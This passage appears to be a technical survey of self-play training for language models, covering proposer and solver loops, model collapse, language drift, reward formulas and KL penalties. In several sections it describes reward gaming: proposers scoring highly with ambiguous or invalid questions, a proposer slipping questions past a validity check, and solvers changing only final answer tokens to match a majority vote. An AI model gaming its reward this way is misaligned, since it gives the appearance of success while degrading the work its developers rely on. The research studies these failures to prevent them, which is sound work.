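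Even small networks with no knowledge of any human language can have biases that match those found in human languages. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, with ten simple networks in each of 300 generations. The networks learned quantifiers, words such as "some" or "most". From random starting points, they came to use monotone ones, like "at least three", which stays true when more objects are added, unlike "exactly three". Simple quantifier words in human languages also tend to be monotone.

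The loops also differ in what else constrains the messages. During SIL's task training, a message must carry enough information for agent B to produce the right German, and people wrote both the French and the German captions. Model collapse experiments usually have no such task. *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse* (Smith, Kirby and colleagues, 2024), a letter to *Nature*, connected collapse to this literature, and a later experiment tested the connection on language models.

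Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on them. Restarting prevents the weights from drifting over generations, but changes still accumulated in the text. After ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B, irregular verb forms had fallen by 42.7%. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic sentence patterns.

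"Wringed" is easy to learn because it follows the regular past-tense rule, but the correct form is "wrung." The model's preference for regular forms therefore helps preserve English for most verbs but introduces errors in irregular ones.

Guo and colleagues also measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Someone who looked only at the first three generations would have concluded that self-training was improving the language. When the researchers started from completely regular artificial text, the score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. Similar end points would be expected if the model's bias, rather than the starting text, determined the outcome.

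Discarding a random 30% of the passages in each generation made no difference, with a final score of 0.33, while discarding the worst 30% kept the score at 0.48. A larger language model identified the worst passages by judging whether a reader could recover the information in a passage, whether its statements were consistent, and whether a summary kept its meaning. This supports the idea that imitation needs a second pressure to keep text informative, such as the German task in SIL. But the judge did not take part in a conversation, and its preferences may have favoured well-structured text directly.

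### What imitation might preserve in a proposer's problems

One could apply SIL to a proposer by training a copy on the proposer's reward, having the copy write problems, and training the original to imitate them. Lu and colleagues tested only speakers and listeners, so what follows is inference. A pretrained model has seen many textbook exercises, so imitation would probably keep the problems in that familiar form. It would be less likely to preserve an unusual condition that makes a problem interesting, and it would not ensure that the problems are correct. "Find the area of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 8" is as easy to imitate as the same question with sides 3, 4 and 5, even though no triangle has sides 3, 4 and 8.

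A proposer also has no equivalent of agent A's French captions. Each caption determines what the English message should mean, and the collection of captions keeps the range of topics fixed. R-Zero's proposer receives only general instructions. If it always chose the most probable word, it would write the same problem every time, and if it sampled instead, its topics could shift from round to round. Absolute Zero varies the prompt by including earlier problems, but the model wrote nearly all of those itself.

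Experiments with fixed models suggest which preferences could take over. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains in which GPT-4's answer to one prompt determined the data in the next. In one task, GPT-4 estimated a coin's probability of landing heads from ten flips, and the next ten flips were simulated with that probability. The chains started at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, but after 12 rounds most estimates were close to 0 or 1, a pattern that also appears in experiments with people. A single answer would hardly have revealed this preference. Treating these final estimates as evidence of GPT-4's prior assumes that it samples its answers, and *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a way to distinguish models that sample from those that decide deterministically.

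The closest test of a proposer's bias is in Ren, Guo and colleagues' *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They gave a language model 20 acronyms, each with a matching list of words, had it write 20 more, and used its output as the examples for the next round. They called an acronym easy if it was also a common English word. The final share of easy acronyms was between 93% and 98% when four to ten of the original 20 were easy, and 44% when only two were. When they carried only hard acronyms into the next round as examples, the final share of easy ones was between 22% and 50%.

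Ren and colleagues explain this with a version of the result for learners who pick the most probable hypothesis. The chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours among those the task or filter allows. A filter for correct problems would then leave the proposer free to move towards the most familiar correct ones. Measures against collapse might not stop this. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that a political bias in GPT-2 kept growing over generations even when countermeasures limited model collapse.

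The acronym experiment had no solver and did not update the model's weights. R-Zero's difficulty reward and its penalty for near-repeats could both counteract a bias toward familiar problems, provided those problems are also easy for the solver. But a standard exercise with larger numbers might earn the difficulty reward and avoid the penalty, even though it is a familiar kind of problem.

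## How a proposer's problems change during self-play

Several research groups have compared the problems a proposer writes early in self-play with those it writes later. They found that the proposer repeated familiar exercises with new numbers and wording, and that a growing share of its questions had no correct answer. Both kinds of problem can earn the proposer a high reward because of how the reward is calculated.

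### What the rewards favour

The loops score a problem by the share of the solver's sampled answers that succeed, here called p. In Absolute Zero, Python decides which answers are correct, and the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and r = 0 if p is 0 or 1.

In R-Zero, p is the share of answers that match the majority answer. Huang and colleagues use

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

and subtract a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

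Two other loops have simpler rewards. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) trained a model to write and answer questions that require a search engine. Its proposer earns 1 − p for any question that passes a validity check, even one the solver never answers correctly. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) had a model write its own problems on a given topic, such as three-digit arithmetic. Its proposer earns 1 unless the solver's answers are all the same or all different.

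With ten sampled answers per question, the rewards compare as follows.

| Loop | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R-Zero, before the penalty | – | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Search Self-play, valid questions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Self-Questioning, arithmetic and algebra | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The dashes mark an impossible case, since at least one answer always matches the majority.

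Absolute Zero pays most for a problem that the solver gets right exactly once. Chance plays a large part in that, so the average reward is more informative. If the solver's true chance of success is s and it makes n attempts, the average is

(1 − s) − (1 − s)^n,

where the last term is the chance that every attempt fails. With ten attempts, this is highest when s is about 0.23. A problem with s = 0.01 earns only 0.09 on average, because all ten attempts usually fail. The formula therefore favours problems that are hard but within the solver's reach.

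The all-or-nothing reward also favours disagreement, though less sharply. Chen and colleagues sample four answers to each question. If a question has two plausible answers and the solver is equally likely to give either, the proposer's average reward is 0.88. If the solver gives one of them 90% of the time, the average falls to 0.34.

Huang and colleagues set R-Zero's proposer reward to peak at p = 0.5 because the solver's reward varies most there, so the solver learns most from a policy-gradient update. That argument assumes that p measures success, but in R-Zero it measures agreement among the solver's answers. If the solver is calibrated, so that the answers it gives half the time are right half the time, then the pseudo-label is right only half the time on the questions with the highest reward. A question with p = 0.9 would have a label that is right nine times in ten, but its reward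 is only 0.2. Absolute Zero's grounded reward avoids this problem.

### R-Zero's gains and its decline

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.57 on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. They also tried a version in which one model plays both roles. The table gives the benchmark average after each round and the share of pseudo-labels that Google's Gemini judged correct.

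| Round | Two models: score | Two models: correct labels | One shared model: score | One shared model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.06 | 71.0% | 47.31 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.44 | 56.2% | 46.95 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.12 | 48.8% | 45.57 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.52 | 42.2% | 43.89 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. When the proposer and solver were separate models, the score peaked in the third round, but when one model played both roles, it fell from the second round on. Training the proposer helped at first. In the main comparison, R-Zero scored 49.93, while a solver trained on an untrained proposer's questions scored 45.01.

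Huang and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions per round. By that standard, label accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and then 63% over the first three rounds. The two judges give different accuracies, but both show a decline. Because the data gate rejects questions with agreement rates above 0.7, a calibrated solver's labels could be right at most 70% of the time. The first-round accuracy of 79% is above that limit, so by GPT-4o's judgement the majority answers were initially more reliable than the votes suggested.

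The questions seemed to get harder as well. The first-round solver's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of the first round's questions, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of rising difficulty, but an increase in ill-posed questions would also lower the match rate.

The researchers doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the later decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until its label accuracy had fallen to 48.8%. Because the declines began at such different accuracies, the researchers suspect a form of model collapse. But a small model may tolerate fewer errors than a large one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either decline the wrong labels caused.

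Other groups have reproduced the decline. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's average score fell from 49.1 in the third round to 42.9 in the fifth. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued to the tenth round, when the average was 34.60, far below the untrained model's 46.17. By then, the majority answer was right on only 2.06% of the valid questions. Shafayat and colleagues observed a similar false consensus when a solver trained too long on its own votes.

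### Questions that score well because they are flawed

Li, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round of R-Zero and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. A question failed if it was ambiguous, lacked a necessary condition or contradicted itself. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that had passed the data gate, it was 27.64%.

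Huang and colleagues had expected ill-posed questions to produce very little agreement, so that the gate would remove them. Some do, but a question with two readings can pass easily. If a solver's answers to the ambiguous question about the whole numbers between 1 and 10 split evenly between 10 and 8, the question earns the maximum reward of 1, while a clearly worded version might get ten identical answers and earn nothing. The gate still does some good, since removing it lowered R-Zero's mathematics average from 49.07 to 47.35.

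Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions harm the solver by training it on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The two solvers did about equally well early on, but the one trained on the repaired questions finished at 49.91 and the other at 46.54. This is stronger evidence than the round-by-round figures because most of the training set was identical. However, a much stronger model made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways.

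These questions resemble the "punk" messages in the translation game, since in both cases the reward doesn't depend on what the text means to a person. But "punk" earned no more than "child" once agent B had learned to read it, whereas an ambiguous question can earn more than a clear one. The reward therefore selects for the drift instead of only permitting it, a process Ferbach and colleagues analysed for image generators. A fluency reward wouldn't help, because the question about whole numbers is already good English.

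Checking answers with Python prevents wrong labels, but the proposer can still write pointless problems. For example, a program that adds and multiplies forty numbers in turn has a definite output, but predicting it may teach the solver little beyond careful copying. If the solver fails nine attempts out of ten, Absolute Zero's formula still gives the problem a reward of 0.9. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third role, a Guide, to counter degenerate problems that score well.

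Rewards can rise during self-play while the amount of learnable structure in the proposer's problems fluctuates. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a loop with Absolute Zero's three task types for nine rounds and measured epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable structure a set of problems contains. Rewards rose gradually for all three task types, but epiplexity was highly unstable.

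Some degenerate output is much easier to recognise. In *Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model in both roles and added a reward for quality, which the model itself assigned. Stash's *Trend 1 — Self-play, but only with an Anchor*, an unsigned summary of conference papers, reports that without the quality reward, training collapsed into gibberish resembling Python classes. If that account is right, this collapse is the closest match in self-play to the structural drift of agents that repeated "table" or "camping". The quality score is not grounded, because it comes from the model itself, so it can help only while the model still gives gibberish low scores.

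### A small penalty that stopped valid questions

The proposer in Search Self-play starts from an answer, such as Castle Drogo, a country house in Devon. It searches a copy of Wikipedia and writes a question that leads to that answer. The solver then has to find the answer through its own searches. An unanswerable question would earn the proposer the full reward of 1, so the system first gives the solver the documents the proposer found and discards the question if the solver still cannot answer it.

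Lu, Wen and colleagues describe how a proposer can get around this check. After looking up five biographies, it could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can answer from those documents, but the question is hopeless for anyone who has to search all of Wikipedia. The researchers therefore mix four unrelated documents into the check, which makes it harder for such questions to pass.

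In the main runs, a question that failed the checks earned a reward of 0, and the share of valid questions rose from almost nothing to about half. When failure earned −0.1 instead, that share fell towards zero.

The update rule explains the difference. Lu, Wen and colleagues trained the proposer with REINFORCE and no baseline, so a reward of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while a positive reward makes a valid question more likely. A reward of −0.1 makes the rejected question less likely without directing the model towards any particular alternative, and most of the alternatives were also invalid. The proposer's output became more random and failed more often, which brought more penalties. Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose, but only because the solver kept practising on a small store of old questions.

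In this failure, the update turned a small penalty into a loss of valid questions. Neither language drift nor model collapse describes it, because the reward correctly ranked valid questions above invalid ones and no model learned by imitating the invalid ones.

### The same exercise in different words

A proposer can also write valid questions that differ only on the surface. To measure this, Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of new questions that repeated an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. Some increase is expected because the stock of earlier questions grows, but the share fell from 59% to 53% in the team's own modified loop, where the stock also grew.

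R-Zero's repetition penalty decreased over the same period, so by that measure the questions were becoming more varied. But the penalty doesn't detect two kinds of repetition. It compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse questions from the last round without being penalized. It also relies on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, so it can miss puzzles that require the same calculation but share few phrases, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels.

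Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort samples of 200 training questions by how they were constructed and what they asked for. The five largest groups made up 17% of the questions in R-Zero's first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero's own clustering split the most common type of question into 22 clusters. Because the penalty for a question equals its cluster's share of the batch, splitting a type this way reduces the penalty. If a type fills 40% of a batch, each question loses 0.4 when the type forms one cluster, but less than 0.02 when it is split into 22 equal clusters.

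R-Zero instructs the proposer to write a brand-new problem from any field of mathematics and to avoid textbook clichés, but these instructions evidently did not prevent the narrowing.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the narrowing in the proposer's questions took place between the first and second rounds. Their loop was based on R-Zero, but the solver learned to match the proposer's own answer instead of the majority answer. The narrowing showed up in the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different question types, but a measure of word overlap hardly changed during the whole run.

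Between the same two rounds, the solver's average agreement rate on the new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both later values are above the gate's upper limit of 0.7, so most questions had become too easy to use. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the larger model's questions passed the gate. The increase in easy questions is surprising because the proposer receives little reward for them. The solver may have learned the proposer's few templates faster than the proposer could switch to new ones. In Huang and colleagues' version, the solver trains for 15 steps in each round and the proposer for only 5.

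Random sampling, which removed the herons in the collapse example, is too slow to explain this. With 8,000 questions per round, sampling alone would reduce the expected variety by one part in 8,000 per round, or about 0.06% over five rounds. Selection by reward can act within a single round. Dineen and colleagues also trained a model by ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The entropy of its next-token probabilities fell from 0.59 to 0.10 within 100 steps. That run had no proposer and no successive generations, so reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's output without either. Selection by reward explains the cause better than model collapse, which Huang and colleagues suspected, although model collapse does fit the symptom.

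### Memory, masks and novelty rewards

The proposed cures for narrowing change what counts as a repeat, how far back the comparison reaches, or which words the proposer can use.

R-Diverse does the first two. Another language model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names in place of chickens or cars. A second model turns the program into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two such lists shows how alike the solutions are. The system stores these lists from every round and subtracts a penalty of

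0.5 × [largest similarity − 0.5]₊ + 0.5 × [average similarity − 0.25]₊,

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first term discourages copies of a single earlier question, and the second discourages a return to well-covered areas. If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest predecessor and 0.35 to the average one, the penalty is 0.25. That is half of the largest difficulty reward in this system, which uses a scale from 0 to 0.5. The solver also repeats some old questions, which make up 30% of its training set.

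With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving for five rounds and reached 52.59, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 56.46, compared with 54.69. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the 4B model's score to 49.62, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it to 50.50. The memory therefore contributed more, which suggests that repeating questions from earlier rounds did more harm than rewording them within a round.

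*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) also compares new problems with those from earlier rounds. It trains a detector that uses the solver's internal representations to recognise problems similar to those the solver has already practised. The proposer loses reward when the detector recognises a new problem as similar to these.

Dineen and colleagues use vocabulary dropout, which blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could write for each batch, except the few it needs for formatting. The blocked tokens keep changing, so the proposer cannot settle on a fixed wording. With 25% blocked, the 8-billion-parameter model used 2,868 different tokens in its questions, compared with 1,881 without dropout.

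The effect on the solver depended on the model's size. For the 8-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 39.4 to 43.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5.

Random masks could create variety just by producing nonsense, so Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check the fifth-round questions that passed the gate when 25% of tokens were blocked.

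| Model | Masking | Passed the gate | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | None | 946 | 850 | 275 |
| 4 billion | 25% | 1,222 | 925 | 269 |
| 8 billion | None | 510 | 465 | 163 |
| 8 billion | 25% | 1,408 | 1,112 | 325 |

The problems with correct answers were still more varied with dropout. For the larger model, dropout doubled the number of these problems, although their share fell from 32% to 23%. For the smaller model, the number hardly changed, which fits its lower benchmark score.

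In a separate test, they trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model only on questions whose answers a stronger model had confirmed. It scored 41.3 with questions from the dropout run and 38.2 with questions from the ordinary run, so the benefit did not depend on the noisy rewards inside the loop.

The table also shows how much these figures depend on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini judged about 90% of the questions from the unmodified loop well-posed, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol judged only 27.64% of R-Zero's fifth-round training questions valid. The two loops differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap. A weaker judge may overlook a missing condition and solve the question anyway. GPT-4.1-mini's own answers matched only about a third of the proposer's, which suggests that many of these questions had a flaw in the wording or the answer.

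Li, Huang and colleagues retested three of the methods against their own system, R-Quest, which rewards both validity and novelty. Each score is a method's average over seven mathematics benchmarks in its best round out of five. OctoThinker-3B is a model derived from Llama.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
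| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

In these tests, R-Diverse led R-Zero by 0.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. OCNR scored slightly below R-Zero on the second model. The developers of a competing method ran the tests, and comparing best rounds misses the benefit of a method that mainly prevents later decline. Even so, the results suggest that more variety raises R-Zero's peak score only slightly.

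R-Quest's ten-round runs help separate the effects of narrowing from those of invalid questions. The complete system ended at 51.92, its highest score. Without the novelty reward, performance declined mildly in later rounds but stayed above the untrained model's, whereas without the validity reward it collapsed late in training. Invalid questions were therefore the greater danger in long runs. However, R-Quest's solver first learned to recognise invalid questions from examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled, so the validity reward depended on outside help, unlike the novelty reward.

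### Two loops in which variety held

A proposer's problems do not always narrow during self-play. In Search Self-play, the mix of topics stayed balanced throughout training, while another language model rated the questions as increasingly difficult. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 49.5. The run was not unusually short, lasting between 150 and 200 steps, whereas R-Zero's decline began after 45 solver steps.

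But this proposer is given the subjects of its questions. Each question starts from an answer drawn at random from a fixed list of 50,000, which the researchers took from public training sets. About 26% of the answers concern people, 13% times and dates, and 9% places. The list fixes the range of subjects from outside, as the French captions did for agent A in the translation game. The balance of topics is good evidence that such a list works, but little evidence of how a proposer would behave without one. Lu, Wen and colleagues also measured topics by the words that questions share, so they could have missed a single template applied to many different castles and politicians.

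The evidence from Chen and colleagues is weaker. They report that writing one problem at a time, with regular updates to the proposer, was enough to maintain variety. They compared these problems with 6,400 arithmetic problems that the untrained model wrote in advance, 16 at a time, after being told to vary the difficulty. In a plot of the two sets, the problems written during training were much more spread out. This shows that self-play produced more variety than simply asking the untrained model for it, but it doesn't show that the variety lasted throughout training.

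The arithmetic problems became more complex. An early one was 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 steps the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver's accuracy on a separate test of three-digit multiplication rose from 79.1% to 94.8%. The 94.8% is the best result within 100 steps, averaged over three runs, so it would not reflect a later decline.

The second problem also shows how greater difficulty can introduce errors. The solver divided 384 by 104, dropped the fraction and answered 235, but the correct answer is about 235.69. If most of its sampled answers had contained the same mistake, the majority vote would have rewarded it. The problem was valid and new, so neither a validity check nor a novelty reward would have caught the error.

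### A curriculum has no original to return to

Researchers could measure the damage in the translation game by comparing the English messages with human captions, and in the collapse experiments by testing later models against real articles. A proposer's questions have no such reference. Its first questions can't serve as one, because they are only what the base model happened to write, and the solver needs different questions once it has mastered them.

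Suppose a proposer writes linear equations in the first round and quadratic ones in the third, after the solver has learned to solve linear equations. The KL divergence between the two rounds would be very large, even though the training is meant to produce this change. If the proposer kept writing the same linear equations, the divergence would be zero and the solver would learn nothing more. Judging proposers by how close they stay to the first round would therefore favor the one that had stopped helping the solver improve.

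R-Diverse's questions became harder, as intended. The solver from the first round got 55% of that round's questions right, but only 41% of those from the fifth. The proposer also kept pace with the solver: in every round, the previous round's solver answered between 47% and 51% of the new questions correctly. Benchmark scores kept rising, although by the standards of the earlier experiments, a shift this large in the questions would have counted as drift.

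There is no correct amount of variety either. R-Quest compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and withholds the reward if any is of the same type. A question passes about 43% of the time if its type makes up 10% of the batch, and about 6% of the time if its type makes up 30%. When Li, Huang and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons to 16, the five most common types fell from 30.0% to 16.8% of the fourth round's questions, but the solver scored lower in every round than it had with eight. The researchers suspect that the stricter rule also removed harder versions of familiar exercises. Those can still be useful, as difficult quadratic equations are to a student who has only solved easy ones.

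A problem can be judged by whether its question has a definite answer and its label is correct, without comparing it to the proposer's earlier problems. R-Zero's problems clearly got worse by these standards, because the share of valid questions and the accuracy of the labels both fell. Narrowing is harder to judge, since concentrating on one topic for a while may be useful training for the solver.

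The most direct test of a set of questions is to train a fresh model on them and measure how much it improves, as Dineen and colleagues did. The result depends on the benchmarks, which in these experiments cover mathematics from school level to olympiads. If a proposer started writing questions in a branch of mathematics that the benchmarks leave out, those questions could be sound and instructive without raising the score.

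## Keeping the model close to its starting point

A proposer has to change what it writes as its solver improves, but many remedies for language drift limit how far a model can change. Some penalise departures from the model's original behaviour. Others keep training it on human text, reset its weights or stop updating it.

### What a KL penalty trades

Training with a KL penalty maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

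where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, start from the known solution to this problem. For a prompt x, the best possible policy gives output y the probability

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Majority voting and repeated selection led to the same formula.

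Suppose 10% of the reference model's questions earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At the optimum, the average reward and the distance from the reference depend on β as follows.

| β | Average reward | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The divergence levels off at log 10, about 2.30, its value when the model writes only the rewarded tenth. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in reward always equals β times the sum of two divergences, one from the trained model to the reference and one in the opposite direction. At β = 0.5 the two divergences are 0.41 and 0.29, so the reward rises by 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, from 0.10 to 0.45.

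They also compared real training methods with this limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. Two common reinforcement-learning algorithms got clearly less reward than the limit allows for how far they moved the model from its starting point. Best-of-N, which draws N answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. This agrees with the result of the picture game, where the speaker that people understood best only chose among a frozen model's captions.

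The formula also shows why a KL penalty can protect English. Two outputs with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The task reward in the translation game treated "punk" and "child" alike once agent B could read both, so a KL penalty would favour "child". But a large enough difference in reward can outweigh the penalty. If the reference model writes "child" 1,000 times as often as "punk" and β is 0.05, the optimum switches to "punk" once that word raises the log-probability of the German caption by more than 0.05 × log 1,000, or about 0.35, which means making the caption about 1.4 times as probable.

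A flawed reward makes it harder to choose β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the loss from training on a flawed reward instead of the true one grows as the error increases and as β falls. A weak penalty therefore gives the model more room to exploit the error.

### Close on average, wrong in places

The divergence is an average over prompts, so a large change that affects few of them adds little to it. Suppose one caption in 100 mentions a child, and the trained agent always writes "punk" there, where the reference gives that word a probability of 1 in 1,000. This adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence on each of those captions, but only 0.07 to the average over all captions. That is as small as the divergence at the strongest penalty in the table above, even though one word has completely lost its meaning.

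Changing an answer adds little to the divergence penalty, for a similar reason. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines solvers rewarded for matching the majority answer and notes that a solver can raise its reward by changing only the last few tokens. Suppose the solver writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then answers "1", which the reference model would do with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The total divergence is again 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.001, which Shafayat and colleagues used in the runs that collapsed, this reduces the reward by 0.007, while agreement with the majority adds 1. Changing the reasoning, with a divergence of 1 per token, would reduce the reward by 0.5.

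The remedy in *Don't Peek at the Answer* is to leave the answer tokens out of both the reward update and the KL penalty, so that training acts only on the reasoning. The paper proves that a solver could then collapse only by changing its reasoning, with a KL penalty proportional to the length of the text, but the proof assumes that such a collapse alters a constant fraction of the tokens. A solver that makes the same mistake in one line of every solution would alter very few tokens, and its answers could still agree perfectly. The method usefully removes the easiest way to reach a constant answer, but the claim that training can then only improve the reasoning is too strong.

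Whether the reference stays fixed also matters. In the example of the divisors of 360, the wrong answer 20 kept becoming more probable because each round measured distance from the latest model. With β = 1 and the original model as a permanent reference, the probability of 20 would rise from 0.60 to 0.80 and stop. A correct answer that started at 0.60 would also stop at 0.80, so the fixed reference limits learning as well as shared mistakes. With β = 0.001, even a fixed reference would let the probability rise to practically 1.

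### How well penalties have worked

In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues compared several remedies for language drift in the translation game. They ran each remedy five times for 50,000 updates and tuned its settings separately.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent B | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Both agents, no remedy | 33.2 | 29.6 |
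| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Supervised self-play | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Joint training lowered the English score by 6.7 points, and the KL penalty recovered only 1.2 of them. Like the model behind Lee and colleagues' fluency reward, the penalty's reference was a language model trained on English transcripts, with no access to the French sentence. A penalty for moving away from the original translator might have worked better. But in the picture game, where the reference was the original captioning model, the penalty recovered less than half of the loss in people's understanding.

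The useful range of β can be narrow when training for reasoning. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on tokens the model is confident about. On a programming benchmark, the model scored 26.6% with no penalty, 29.4% with a coefficient of 0.001 and 26.2% with 0.005. Without the penalty, repetition increased and training became unstable, while the larger coefficient slowed learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning tasks, concludes that a KL penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy somewhat. According to the study, this should help when the base model is already capable and obstruct learning when it is weak. Developers still use the method at the largest scales. *Ring-Zero* (2026) used a penalty for diverging from a frozen reference model to stabilise the first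 training stage of a trillion-parameter model.

When the reward comes from the model itself, a penalty has mostly delayed collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested four rewards based on a model's own confidence, with and without a penalty coefficient of 0.005. The penalty kept the answers longer and more varied for a while, but they still collapsed. He et al. make the stronger claim that tuning cannot remove this kind of collapse. Their experiments support that claim for the settings people use in practice. A very strong penalty towards a fixed reference would prevent collapse, but only by preventing most of the training.

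None of these experiments trained a proposer. They bear most directly on the solver, whose reward in R-Zero is also self-generated.

### Replaying human data between games

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) coined the term supervised self-play (S2P) in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*. They wanted to train a listener to understand an expert speaker of a given language, using as few human examples as possible. In one of their two games, the speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values, in a language that has a separate word for each of the 60 values. The other is the picture game, with nine distractors and English captions.

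Agents learned best when they used all their human examples before any self-play. A small version of the first game, with ten values and ten words, shows why. The examples gave the meanings of only some of the words. After learning those, the agents used self-play to assign the remaining words to the remaining values, since the reward required a different word for each. When self-play came first, the agents developed a complete code of their own. The examples then corrected only the words they included, so two words could end up with the same meaning and the code no longer worked.

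The problem persisted even when the agents' own codes had the same structure as the target language. Lowe and colleagues constructed such codes directly, and the learners still needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy.

In the picture game, agents that trained on human captions only before self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between caption training and self-play. During the alternating runs, the listener's accuracy on human captions usually fell after a block of self-play and rose above its earlier level after the next block of supervised updates. Lowe and colleagues regard self-play as a form of regularisation because, among the languages consistent with the human examples, it favours those that also work in the game. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly. The alternating schedules produced similar results, and the researchers doubt that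 their ranking would hold in other tasks.

In another experiment, 50 agents learned from the same 10,000 captions but started from different random weights, and they often matched the same caption to different pictures. A single student trained to imitate all 50 understood the target language better than an agent trained alone. A majority vote among the 50 was better still, but it requires running all of them. Combining the agents probably works because they share the captions but each develops its own habits.

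A population of solvers would benefit less from imitating one another, because solvers that start from the same pretrained model share its misconceptions. Imitation could remove only the habits that differ between them.

### English that collapsed after 150,000 steps

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found that replaying human data may only postpone drift. They trained both agents in the translation game with the loss

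L = L_task + α L_human,

where L_task measures the error in the German, L_human is the negative log-likelihood of human translations, and α sets the weight of the human data. English BLEU held up well at first, then suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. The collapse recurred when they repeated the training.

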